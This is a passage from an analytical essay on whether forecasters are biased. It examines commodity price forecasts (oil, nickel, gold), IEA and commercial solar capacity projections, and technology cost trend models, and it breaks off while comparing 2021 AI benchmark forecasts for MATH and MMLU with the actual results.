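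The pooled figures also combine very different results. Three years ahead, the Bank's squared error was almost five times that of a no-change forecast for metals, but less than a fifth for fertilizers. Warr's overall judgment was that if the Bank had applied its own cost-benefit rules to its forecasting, "the activity would surely be discontinued". However, he does not separate rising from falling markets, so his results do not show whether the Bank's forecasts were usually too low when prices rose.

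Later comparisons have given mixed results for expert judgment. *Forecasting Commodity Prices* (Husain and Bowman, 2004), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compared three kinds of forecast for 15 commodities: judgment, models that used only past prices, and models that also used futures. For most commodities, current prices tended to move towards futures prices over the long run, so a model could forecast a rise when futures were unusually high relative to the current price, and a fall when they were unusually low. The futures-based models were more accurate than judgment and more often right about direction, especially at longer horizons.

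The World Bank working paper *Forecasting Industrial Commodity Prices* (Arroyo Marioli, Khadan and colleagues, 2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion about long horizons. It tested six approaches on oil and six industrial metals. Futures did well at short horizons, while consensus forecasts and a large economic model did well at long ones. Oxford Economics, which supplies the economic model and so has an interest in the result, says the comparison covered aluminium, copper and crude oil from early 2015 to early 2022. Those seven years contain only three separate two-year periods, so a few more years of data could easily change the ranking at longer horizons. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook, April 2024* (2024) recommends using several approaches and adding judgment about information that statistical models miss.

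Both comparisons rank methods by accuracy, which does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. A forecast that is less accurate than futures prices can still be more accurate than assuming no change, because futures usually beat that assumption, though only by a modest margin.

Figuerola-Ferretti and colleagues compared 3,001 oil price forecasts, made by 58 firms between 2006 and 2019, with both benchmarks. They left out forecasts for the year in which they were made. They matched each remaining forecast with the oil price on the day it was made and with the average price of the 12 futures contracts for the target year, so that the forecast and both benchmarks had the same horizon and reflected the same market conditions.

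Futures prices were more accurate than both the analysts and the no-change forecast, and their advantage over the analysts grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Some firms beat the no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin. But the published regression across firms implies that firms' squared errors were on average about 1.2 times those of the no-change forecast. This average is only a rough guide because it gives a firm with one forecast as much weight as a firm with dozens.

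Cortazar and colleagues used many of the same analysts' forecasts, together with those of international institutions and the US government, from 2010 to 2015. Their study is sometimes useful as data on what analysts expected, but it did not test the forecasts' accuracy. Their model assumes, rather than tests, that the forecasts are noisy but unbiased estimates of future prices.

### Oil before and after 2008

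Oil prices rose for most of the period from 2003 to mid-2008. In June 2008 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of the "poor recent record" of commodity futures and asked whether policymakers should continue to use them. Surveys of experts were not an obvious alternative. Figuerola-Ferretti and colleagues report that the economists Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian tested monthly forecasts collected by Consensus Economics, a British firm, and found them less accurate than both futures prices and a forecast that the price would not change. A later study that added forecasts from the US Energy Information Administration and the Economist Intelligence Unit found that expert forecasts were at best moderately more accurate than the no-change forecast.

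Some statistical models did much better during the rise, but this was partly luck. The study of benchmarks describes a well-known model of the oil market that predicted real prices better than a no-change forecast between 1991 and 2010. Other researchers found that this success came mainly from the upward trend of 2002–2007. A similar model was not competitive between 2008 and 2018. Any method would have looked good if it leaned upwards during the earlier rise or downwards during the crash that followed.

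Analysts' forecasts were far too high before the next large fall. Figuerola-Ferretti and colleagues reproduce the forecasts that Bloomberg's financial data service listed at the end of January 2014. Nineteen firms' forecasts for 2015 averaged about $95 a barrel, and the lowest was $83.75. Oil collapsed later in 2014 and averaged about $49 in 2015, so all nineteen were too high by at least $34. Most of the forecasts were close to the price at the time, and the analysts had neither extended a rise nor predicted a crash. A no-change forecast would have missed by about as much.

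A study covering 2003 to early 2008 would have found oil forecasters biased downwards, while one covering only 2014 and 2015 would have found them biased upwards. Neither period is long enough to separate a lasting bias from a surprise that affected every forecast at once.

### Nickel in 2007

How accurate a forecast looks can change within a year. In December 2006, analysts expected nickel to fall by 38% in 2007. In April, McIntyre (2007) reported in *Consensus Commodity Price Forecasts* that nickel had risen by 45%. Uranium, which analysts had expected to fall by 6%, had risen by nearly 57%. He added that analysts had been slow to change their estimates, which were still well below actual prices.

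The gap for nickel was 83 percentage points, and the price would have had to fall by 57% from its April level to reach the forecast by December. But nickel peaked in May and ended the year roughly a quarter below its starting price. The forecast that had looked badly wrong in April was right about the direction and too low by about 13 points, while a forecast of no change was too high by about 25.

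The answer also depends on which price they were forecasting. Commodity analysts often predict the average price for the year. Nickel was so expensive in the first half of 2007 that its average for the year was above its starting price, so by that measure the forecast of a large fall was wrong. An evaluator therefore has to choose both the closing date and the measure before seeing the outcome. Choosing April because the price was then far above the forecast would be a small example of the selection problem.

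### The gold survey

A long annual survey avoids some of these choices. Each January, the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), a trade body, asks analysts to forecast the average prices of gold, silver, platinum and palladium for the year. Lamprecht analysed the results from 1997 to 2024 in *Forecast Survey*, an article for the association. Over all years and metals, the median forecast differed from the average market price by only about 1%. In a typical year, however, it was around 9% too high or too low.

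The errors were small on average because they largely cancelled. Analysts tended to forecast too low when prices rose significantly and too high when prices fell. Lamprecht classified years as rising if the price gained more than 3%. In those years, the upper quartile of the forecasts, the value that a quarter of analysts exceeded, was the most accurate summary about 66% of the time. In the other years, the lower quartile was best about 71% of the time. The median was best in only about 6% of cases.

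Sorting sound forecasts by outcome produces this same pattern, as in the earlier coin-toss example, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that analysts underestimate movements in both directions. If a metal's price were equally likely to rise or fall 10% each year, forecasts of no change would have an average error of zero and an average absolute error of 10%, close to Lamprecht's results.

Lamprecht also sorts the years by forecast, which is the fairer test. When most analysts expected a rise of more than 3%, they were right about 89% of the time. When most expected a smaller rise or a fall, they were right only about 57% of the time, so more than four in ten of those years brought a rise they had not predicted. Analysts may have been too ready to expect weak prices, or precious metals may have happened to do well in that period. The figures do not show how large the unexpected rises were.

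They do weaken Lamprecht's proposed rule to use the upper quartile when expecting a rising year and the lower quartile otherwise. The rule depends on guessing the direction correctly, and for weak years the analysts' guesses were little better than chance.

A bias of 3% or 4% a year could have gone undetected despite the close match over 28 years. If errors are roughly normal, an average miss of 9% implies a standard deviation of about 11%, so the standard error of the mean is 11/√28, or about 2%. Because metal prices often move together, pooling four metals reduces this uncertainty less than pooling four independent series would. The pooled 1% figure could also combine forecasts that were too low for gold with forecasts that were too high for another metal.

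Gold then rose sharply. The table shows the two most recent surveys.

| Year | January consensus, per ounce | Average price | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $2,735 | about $3,432 | about +$697 |
| 2026 | $4,742 | about $4,500, as expected in August | about −$242, if that proves right |

The 2025 consensus comes from *LBMA Gold Price Forecast 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker of the survey. LBMA's *2026 Precious Metals Forecast Survey* (2026) gives the lowest forecast for 2026 as $4,000, which is $568 above the 2025 average and implies that gold averaged $3,432 in 2025.

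The 2025 gold forecast was too low by about 20% of the actual price, more than twice the typical miss. Gold's lowest price that year was $2,633, so the consensus was at most 4% above the price in early January. Analysts had expected little change and missed a large rise. The other metals rose too, and BullionVault's *Gold $5000 Forecast for 2026 as Analysts Chase the Price Surge* (2025) quotes a strategist who called the forecasts collectively the largest underestimate in the survey's history. Platinum averaged $1,274.73, according to the LBMA (2026), while the highest forecast was $1,100. Because the average was above every forecast, the miss must have come from a surprise or a bias that all the analysts shared, rather than from scatter among them.

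The new survey's gold consensus of $4,741.97 was almost exactly a forecast of no change, because gold was already trading at about $4,747 when the survey appeared on 20 January. The consensus looked like a dramatic change of mind because it was 38% above the 2025 average, and BullionVault's *Gold and Silver Forecasts 'Beyond Outlandish' After 2025's Bad Miss* (2026) described the survey's forecasts as the most bullish of the century.

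Reuters polls show the same thing. According to *Analysts ramp up gold price forecasts as global uncertainties mount* (2026), analysts polled in early 2025 expected gold to average $2,700 in 2026. By October they expected $4,275, and in early 2026 they expected $4,746.50. The forecast had risen by 76% in a year, about as much as gold itself. Analysts had followed the price up without predicting either a further rise or a return to the old level.

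Gold reached a record of nearly $5,600 at the end of January and then fell to about $4,550 by late April. Analysts still raised their 2026 forecast to $4,916, according to Index.vn's *analysts raise 2026 gold price forecast despite a sharp decline* (2026). It helps explain the increase that a forecast of the annual average includes the months that have already passed, and prices had been high for much of that time. By August, according to Kitco's *LBMA snapshot survey predicts gold price average near $4,500/oz by year-end* (2026), 16 respondents to a smaller LBMA survey expected an average of about $4,500. If they are right, the January forecast will have been about 5% too high.

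That would offset about a quarter of the 2025 miss in percentage terms. The earlier record is also long enough that the 2025 error changes the average little. If the average error from 1997 to 2024 was zero, adding a miss of 20% would raise it to only 0.7%. The survey therefore shows that gold analysts sometimes miss a large rise, but gives no strong evidence that they generally forecast too low.

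### Herding and prizes

Critics sometimes blame herding when a whole panel misses in the same direction. An analyst who herds moves a forecast towards the consensus, perhaps because being wrong alone harms a reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. If an analyst's own estimate is $110 but the analyst publishes $105 because the consensus is $100, the outcome will tend to be above the forecast. The outcome will tend to be below the forecast when the analyst's own estimate is below the consensus.

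Cortazar and colleagues cite studies by the economist Christian Pierdzioch and co-authors that found anti-herding, rather than herding, in oil forecasts and later in forecasts of nine metals. Analysts who anti-herd deliberately move away from the consensus. If the consensus is below $110, for example, an analyst who expects $110 might publish a forecast of $115.

Prizes can encourage analysts to make unusual forecasts. The LBMA (2026) awards a gold bar to the analyst whose forecast for each metal is closest to the actual average. An analyst who gives the same forecast as many others has little chance of being the single closest, but one who gives an unusual forecast has few competitors if the price goes that way. For 2026, the gold forecasts ranged from $4,000 to $6,050, and a few very high ones pulled the mean $121 above the median.

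If analysts move away from the consensus in both directions, anti-herding would not make the consensus too low in a rising market. Herding could keep the consensus low by discouraging analysts from departing from it, but the studies of oil and metals do not support that explanation.

A published consensus can also lag behind the price because some of its forecasts are old. Contributors to Bloomberg's oil survey update their forecasts when they choose, and the list from January 2014 still included one from August 2010. In a rising market, an average that includes old forecasts will be too low even if every analyst's current opinion is sound. Anyone who subtracts the published consensus from the outcome will count this delay as bias. Figuerola-Ferretti and colleagues avoided this error by comparing each forecast with market prices on the day the analyst made it.

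## Solar power: forecasts of capacity and cost

Growth in solar power tends to sustain itself because panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, whereas high copper prices lead mining companies to respond in ways that bring the price back down. The world installed about 135 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021), and 605 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Annual installations grew about 35% a year on average. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach full capacity only in strong sunlight.

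For much of this period and the decade before it, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that annual installations would level off almost immediately.

### Rising installations and flat projections

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* contains projections that run for decades. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, has plotted the solar projections from successive editions on one graph with actual installations, which the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey discusses in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Every year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, but it never seemed to change the general trend after the first year of the projection.

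The projections kept annual installations close to their current level, and some put them lower. Total capacity still rose, but by a smaller percentage each year. If the world has 400 GW and adds 100 GW a year, capacity grows by 25% in the first year and 12.5% in the fifth. In the central scenario of the 2018 edition, installations fell to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2025 the world installed nearly seven times that amount.

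A peer-reviewed study, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), compared the IEA's projections in the editions from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarised it in a column for pv magazine. The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but it greatly underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar, even in its scenarios for meeting climate goals. In the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, which reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, annual solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040. According to the column, actual installations in 2024 were 593 GW.

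The LUT researchers have a stake in the argument, because their own modelling includes about four times as much solar capacity as the IEA's most ambitious scenario. But their comparison of old projections with outcomes does not depend on that modelling, and anyone can repeat it.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA defends the Outlook as a way of exploring different possible futures, not a forecast, as pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) reported. The central scenario in 2018, the New Policies Scenario, assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. The IEA later renamed it the Stated Policies Scenario. Carbon Brief's *'Profound shifts' underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* (2019) explains that this scenario is meant to reflect the outcome of policies that governments have already set out.

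A scenario like this assumes a particular set of policies. If governments later adopt stronger ones, installations can exceed the projection without the IEA having made a mistake. The projection is wrong only if installations would have exceeded it under the old policies too, which nobody can observe once the policies have changed. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, accepts that scenarios are not predictions but says they must be somewhat plausible to be useful.

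Koomey questions whether the conditional statement makes sense. In the 2017 edition, renewing expiring policies almost doubled annual installations in 2040, so policy was the main driver in the IEA's model. He asks why, if policy caused the rapid growth of the previous decade, keeping the same policies would produce no growth. One possible answer is that some policies support a fixed amount of construction. A government that auctions contracts for 10 GW every year will get about 10 GW a year. That answer would not apply to a subsidy open to anyone who installs panels, because such a subsidy attracts more buyers as panels get cheaper.

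The IEA's annual report on renewables allows a more direct test, because it includes a projection for the next five or six years that the IEA does call a forecast. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, compared the editions from 2013 to 2016. Their forecasts had the same shape as the long-range scenarios, with growth in capacity falling in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, compared three later editions. The table gives their figures, which cover all renewables, including wind and hydropower.

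| Edition | Period | Forecast additions (GW) | Actual additions (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 | 132 | more than 153 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 124 | more than 153 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 131 | more than 153 |
| 2020 | 2022–2026 | 1,092 | at least about 3,000 |
| 2021 | 2022–2026 | 1,496 | at least about 3,000 |
| 2022 | 2022–2026 | 1,920 | at least about 3,000 |

The outcomes in the table are lower limits, calculated from other published figures. The world added 153 GW in 2015, and every year from then to 2025 set a new record, so 2016 and 2018 must both have been higher. The calculation for 2022–2026 starts from the IEA's latest forecast, which is almost 4,800 GW in 2026–2031. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) says this is 57% more than in the previous six years, which implies about 3,060 GW for 2020–2025. The IEA's figures for 2025 imply about 1,490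 GW for 2024 and 2025 together, which leaves 1,570 GW for 2020–2023. Since each year was a record, 2022 and 2023 must account for at least half of that. Adding the 1,490 GW for 2024 and 2025 and the 733 GW that the IEA expects for 2026 gives a lower limit of about 3,000 GW.

Even the 2022 forecast, which the IEA published when the first of the five years was almost over, will therefore have been too low by more than a third. The agency had raised its forecast for those years by 404 GW in 2021 and by 424 GW in 2022, but it was still more than 1,000 GW too low. This looks like the under-reaction to news described earlier, but some of the news arrived after these revisions, and two revisions are too few to tell how much of the error was under-reaction.

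The IEA cut its 2016 forecast for all renewables from 132 GW to 124 GW between the 2013 and 2015 editions, then raised it to 148 GW in 2016. Delays to hydropower projects in developing countries had lowered part of the forecast, while the solar forecasts kept rising. An evaluation that used only the total would therefore understate how much the agency had to correct its solar forecasts.

The scenario defence is weaker for these forecasts, because a scenario can assume that policy stays the same, whereas a forecast should include the policies that governments will probably adopt. The IEA could still say that new policies caused the surprises, and it did attribute the 2022 revision to high fossil fuel prices and the policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine. Policy does have large effects. When the United States extended its tax credits by two years at the end of 2020,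 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its solar forecast for 2021–2024 by 17%. But if governments strengthen their support year after year, a forecaster should start to expect it.

The agency did acknowledge that its forecast might be too low. In 2015 it added an "accelerated case", which was 29% above the main forecast in the 2016 edition. Paolo Frankl, who headed its renewable energy division, told journalists that flat growth was not the only possibility. He also argued that, under existing market rules, lower costs did not mean renewables could survive without policies.

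### Commercial forecasters

Consultancies sell forecasts to companies that build factories and power plants, so they can't defend their figures as mere scenarios, but they made similar errors. PV Tech reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024. The world passed that level in 2020, during the pandemic, and installed more than four times as much in 2024.

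In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that the world would install between 124 and 157 GW of solar capacity in 2021. By February 2021 it had raised that range to between 160 and 209 GW, so its new low estimate was above its old high one. The firm acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been either close to the actual figure or significantly below it. IHS Markit, another research firm, forecast 181 GW for 2021, while the IEA, which had just raised its forecasts, expected 145 GW.

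The IEA was therefore more cautious than its competitors in 2021, but the whole profession had forecast too low. The IEA's rules about stated policies cannot explain the errors of consultancies that didn't follow those rules. Events that surprised all the forecasters could explain them, as could a shared reluctance to believe that such fast growth would last.

### Whether the errors were bias

The forecast periods overlap, so the errors are not independent, and critics noticed solar power largely because it grew. For both reasons, the best evidence on whether the errors are bias or noise is what happened after critics singled solar out.

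By October 2016, Christian Breyer, one of the LUT researchers, had told Evans that the IEA had wrongly assumed a flat market for 20 years. Renewable additions then set a record in each of the next nine years. A forecast of no change each year from 2017 to 2025 would have been too low all nine times, which would happen only 1 time in 512 if forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low. The IEA's 2016 edition was lower than a no-change forecast, because it predicted that additions would fall from 148 GW in 2016 to 134 GW in 2017.

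The odds are less extreme than that, because the surprises weren't independent. One new policy or drop in panel prices can raise installations for several years. But this is still better evidence of bias than the gold and oil forecasts provide, because the errors continued in the same direction after public criticism, when the forecasters could see their earlier mistakes.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

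The most recent reports include downward revisions. In October 2025 the IEA forecast 4,600 GW of new renewable capacity for 2025–2030, 248 GW (5%) less than it had forecast a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2025). The IEA cut its forecast for growth in the United States by almost half after the Trump administration reversed policies that had supported wind and solar. Solar accounted for more than 70% of the global reduction. Expected growth in offshore wind had the largest percentage cut, at 27%.

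The agency published its 2026 edition in November. By then the war with Iran had disrupted energy markets, and many governments had strengthened their support for renewables to import less fuel. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) gives the new forecast as about 3,600 GW of added solar capacity over six years.

| Edition | Period | All renewables (GW) | Solar (GW) | Solar per year (GW) |
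|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 4,600 | 3,546 | 591 |
| 2026 | 2026–2031 | almost 4,800 | about 3,600 | about 600 |

Since the world installed 605 GW of solar in 2025, the 2026 forecast is again almost exactly a no-change forecast on average. However, it does not predict a flat line. The IEA expects additions of all renewables to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW, which would end the long run of records. That leaves an average of about 813 GW a year for 2027–2031, close to the 2025 level. (The 11% fall implies that additions in 2025 were about 824 GW, slightly more than the 800 GW the IEA reported in April.)

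Part of the fall in 2026 has already happened. Infobae reports that solar installations in China, which accounted for more than half of the world total in 2025, dropped by 55% in the first nine months of 2026. China had replaced fixed tariffs with compulsory competitive auctions, and PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) describes how developers rushed to finish projects before the change. Some of the record installations in 2025 were therefore projects that would otherwise have been finished in 2026. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA cut its forecast for China by 13%. But the IEA raised its forecasts elsewhere, and its forecast of the world total for 2030 rose from 9,530 GW in the 2025 edition to 9,710 GW.

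Other forecasters also expect a plateau. PV Tech's *Solar PV to become largest global contributor to electricity mix from 2031* reports that DNV, a technical consultancy, predicts annual solar installations will peak in 2026 and then remain stable for several years. DNV expects this because Europe and China lack grid capacity, so operators increasingly have to switch panels off when there is too much sun. This practice, known as curtailment, reduces what a solar farm can earn. De l'Epine (2026), of the IEA's photovoltaic research programme, says that installations cannot reach 1,000 GW a year until new markets such as Africa and Latin America develop. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the world to reach that level by 2030, which would require growth of about 11% a year from 2025.

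Simple extrapolation no longer works as well as it did. A reader commenting on pv magazine's article about the 2018 Outlook suggested replacing the IEA's modellers with a rule that projected the growth rate of the past five years. The IEA's figure of 12% growth in 2025 implies that the world installed about 540 GW in 2024, four times as much as in 2020, for average growth of 41% a year. Projecting that rate would have given a forecast of about 760 GW for 2025, with an error more than twice that of a forecast of no change. Critics would have been right to use the rule in 2018, but it was a poor one by 2025. One year is a short test, however, and growth could recover.

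### Flat demand and falling costs

Koomey has a second objection to the flat projections, based on cost. Each time the cumulative production of a mass-produced device doubles, its unit cost tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate. For solar panels he puts it at 20–25%. The relationship is known as Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who proposed it in 1936:

cost = starting cost × (capacity / starting capacity)^(−b)

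The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b), so a rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. The formula here uses installed capacity as a proxy for cumulative production.

Suppose that the world has 400 GW of solar and adds 100 GW every year. Capacity doubles to 800 GW after four years and doubles again to 1,600 GW after twelve. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its starting level, and at 25% it falls to about 56%. A projection of flat annual installations therefore implies that people will buy no more panels per year even though the price has dropped by more than a third.

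The objection holds even if Wright's law is the wrong description of how costs fall. Costs have fallen by 10% a year since 1980. If they kept falling at that rate regardless of production, they would be at 28% of their starting level after twelve years, and flat demand would be even harder to explain.

Installations could still stay flat if something offsets the lower cost. All the panels in a region produce most of their electricity at the same time of day, so the midday price of electricity can fall as fast as the cost of panels. Curtailment and grid shortages also reduce a developer's income. These problems are now serious in some places, and DNV uses them to justify the plateau in its forecast. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on solar and wind to represent such problems, and says he and colleagues had found similar limits in a US government model. He could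 not understand why the limits should take effect in the first year of every projection, when they had evidently not slowed growth in the year before.

The agency's cost assumptions may also have been too high. Breyer told Evans that its figures for the cost of building solar and wind plants were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, said that the IEA assumed solar system costs would fall by 4% a year, while he expected 5–10%. Over ten years, a fall of 4% a year leaves costs at 66% of their starting level, and a fall of 10% a year leaves them at 35%. A forecaster who assumes the slower fall will expect fewer installations, and therefore less of the learning that lowers costs.

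However, a learning rate estimated from the latest prices may overstate how much cheaper panels have become to make, because those prices are below cost and can't last. The IEA calculates that more than 90% of Chinese manufacturers of solar components are making a loss, and over 70 companies have declared bankruptcy since 2024.

### Experts and trend models

Costs are useful for studying bias because researchers have forecasts from both experts and simple formulas. Meng, Way and colleagues compared the two for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys in which specialists give a range of possible future costs. The models extended past trends, predicting cost from either time or installed capacity. The researchers ran the models as if from various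 past years, then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The longest forecasts covered ten years.

The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from a co-author's institute, the models' median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were often too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says retrospective reviews have found the same fault in many technology forecasts.

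But for five of the six technologies, both the experts and the models predicted costs that were too high. The models only extend past trends, so their error can't come from a forecaster's reluctance to believe in growth. It must have another cause, such as an acceleration that was not visible in the data. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, part of the experts' error also came from this unexpected change, and only the amount by which their error exceeded the models' might be bias.

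Five out of six is weak evidence even of a general underestimate. If each technology were equally likely to beat its forecast or fall short, at least five of six independent technologies would beat theirs about 11% of the time, and these six were not independent. Laura Diaz Anadon, the senior author, notes that the study covers a particular period and a group of related technologies.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested two types of trend model on many technologies, one based on time and the other on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, their forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so one model is not an independent check on the other.

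There may be better ways to use experts than asking them to estimate costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which they instead rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each project has to be customised. Researchers then use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a range of learning rates. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. Solar panels are simple and standardised, which favours fast learning, and an expert can judge those traits without predicting how long a trend will last.

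### How large an ordinary miss should be

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large a trend forecast's errors should be even when its model of costs is correct. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each yearly change is the drift, μ, plus a random shock. The drift is negative when costs are falling. Logarithms turn a constant percentage fall into a straight line. The forecaster estimates μ as the average yearly change over the last m years and extends that trend h years ahead.

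The forecast can miss for two reasons. Over h years the shocks accumulate, and if they are independent with a variance of K² each, their sum has a variance of K² × h. The estimate of the drift is also uncertain, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the estimate by h, which multiplies its variance by h². Adding the two gives:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when h is greater than m, so someone who uses five years of data to forecast ten years ahead should worry more about having the wrong trend than about future shocks.

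For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 annual changes up to 2013. The average change in log cost was −0.10 and K was 0.15. The central forecast ten years ahead was e^(−1), or about 37%, of the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. The error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. Two standard deviations either way give a range from 12% to 109% of the 2013 price.

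Suppose the price fell to 20% of its starting level when the forecaster expected 37%. Panels would cost little more than half as much as predicted, but the error would be only 1.1 standard deviations, which is ordinary for a trend forecast. A price of 10% would be 2.4 standard deviations below the forecast, and would suggest that the trend had changed or that the model was wrong.

The same calculation helps to judge an expert's forecast. Suppose an expert had predicted that the price would fall only to 70%. In logarithms, the expert's total error is ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.25. About −0.61 of that is the trend forecast's error, which the expert could hardly have avoided. The other −0.64 is the distance between the expert's forecast and the trend, which was visible on the day the expert made the forecast. An expert may have a good reason to depart from the trend, such as knowing about a coming shortage.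 But if experts keep departing from trends in the same direction and the outcomes keep failing to justify it, that is evidence of bias.

### What pooling many technologies revealed

The record for one technology is too short to test this formula, so Farmer and Lafond pooled the records of 53, including transistors, chemicals, household appliances and wind turbines. They forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from each possible past date, using only the previous five annual changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by the square root of (h + h²/m). If the model was right, the scaled errors should follow the same known distribution for every technology and horizon.

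The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another. A model in which 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year's change matched the errors well, although direct estimates from the individual series were about 25%.

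For solar panels, allowing for correlated shocks raises the ten-year standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.73. A fall to 10% of the starting price would be only 1.8 standard deviations below the forecast, which is no longer excessive. Anyone who assumes independent shocks will therefore report too many broken trends and biased forecasters.

Farmer and Lafond also tested the trend forecasts for bias and found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than the trend implied, although fewer technologies had enough data. These results give some support for damping trends over long periods, but no reason to expect a cost trend to end within the next few years.

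The selection problem affects this result. The researchers started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones would stall. Leaving them out makes trends look more reliable than they were, so the tendency for progress to slow may be stronger than it appears in the remaining 53.

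The method also covers only costs. Installations depend on costs, policy and grid connections, and may be subject to larger shocks, so forecasts of capacity may have errors of a different size.

### Coal and nuclear power

The IEA has also forecast growth that did not happen. Pielke points out that its Outlooks from 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in electricity from coal, a projection it had cut substantially by 2010. These forecasts came from scenarios based on current policy, the same type in which its solar forecasts levelled off. In *IEA World Energy Outlook*, a critical review of the editions from 2000 to 2020, Teske argues that the agency overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture while it underestimated renewables.

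These errors are partly the same error, because if the IEA forecast total electricity demand correctly but underestimated solar, it had to overestimate another source. That can't explain the coal projections of 2006–2008, because solar was then far too small. Those projections are also evidence against two simple explanations of the solar record: that the IEA damped every trend, and that it preferred low numbers because it thought them safer. In either case, it would not have projected a coal boom.

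Nuclear power is a less clear case. Since 2010, generation has been lower than in every IEA scenario for meeting climate goals. But those scenarios describe what the world would need to do, so the shortfall may be a failure of policy rather than of forecasting.

Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In their own 20 years of data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of about 14% a year. It was among the 13 technologies they removed from their analysis. Experts expected nuclear costs to improve more than they did and solar costs to improve less. In both cases, extending the past trend would have predicted the direction correctly.

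## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Many of the AI forecasts that researchers can now check are forecasts of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Forecasters therefore know that scores must stop rising at 100%, whereas solar installations could in principle keep growing for decades. Tournament organisers usually ask for the best score that any system will have reached by a given date. Because this record cannot fall, a forecast of no change may be too low but never too high.

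The two most important benchmarks here are MATH, which contains problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper give the starting scores in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The best system scored about 7% on MATH at its release in January 2021, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. On MMLU, guessing gives 25%, the language model GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and experts in each subject would score about 90%. The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

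Forecasters in these contests give a probability distribution instead of a single number. They might state the score that they think the result has a 5% chance of falling below, then do the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. A forecaster whose median is 80 and whose 95th percentile is 95 thinks the best score is as likely to be above 80 as below it, and has a 5% chance of passing 95. Over many unrelated questions, half of the results should fall above a well-calibrated forecaster's median and 5% above the 95th percentile. If a forecaster is biased downwards, too many results will land near the top of their distributions.

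### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for 2022 with the results.

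| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to cause errors | 70.4% | 66.6% |

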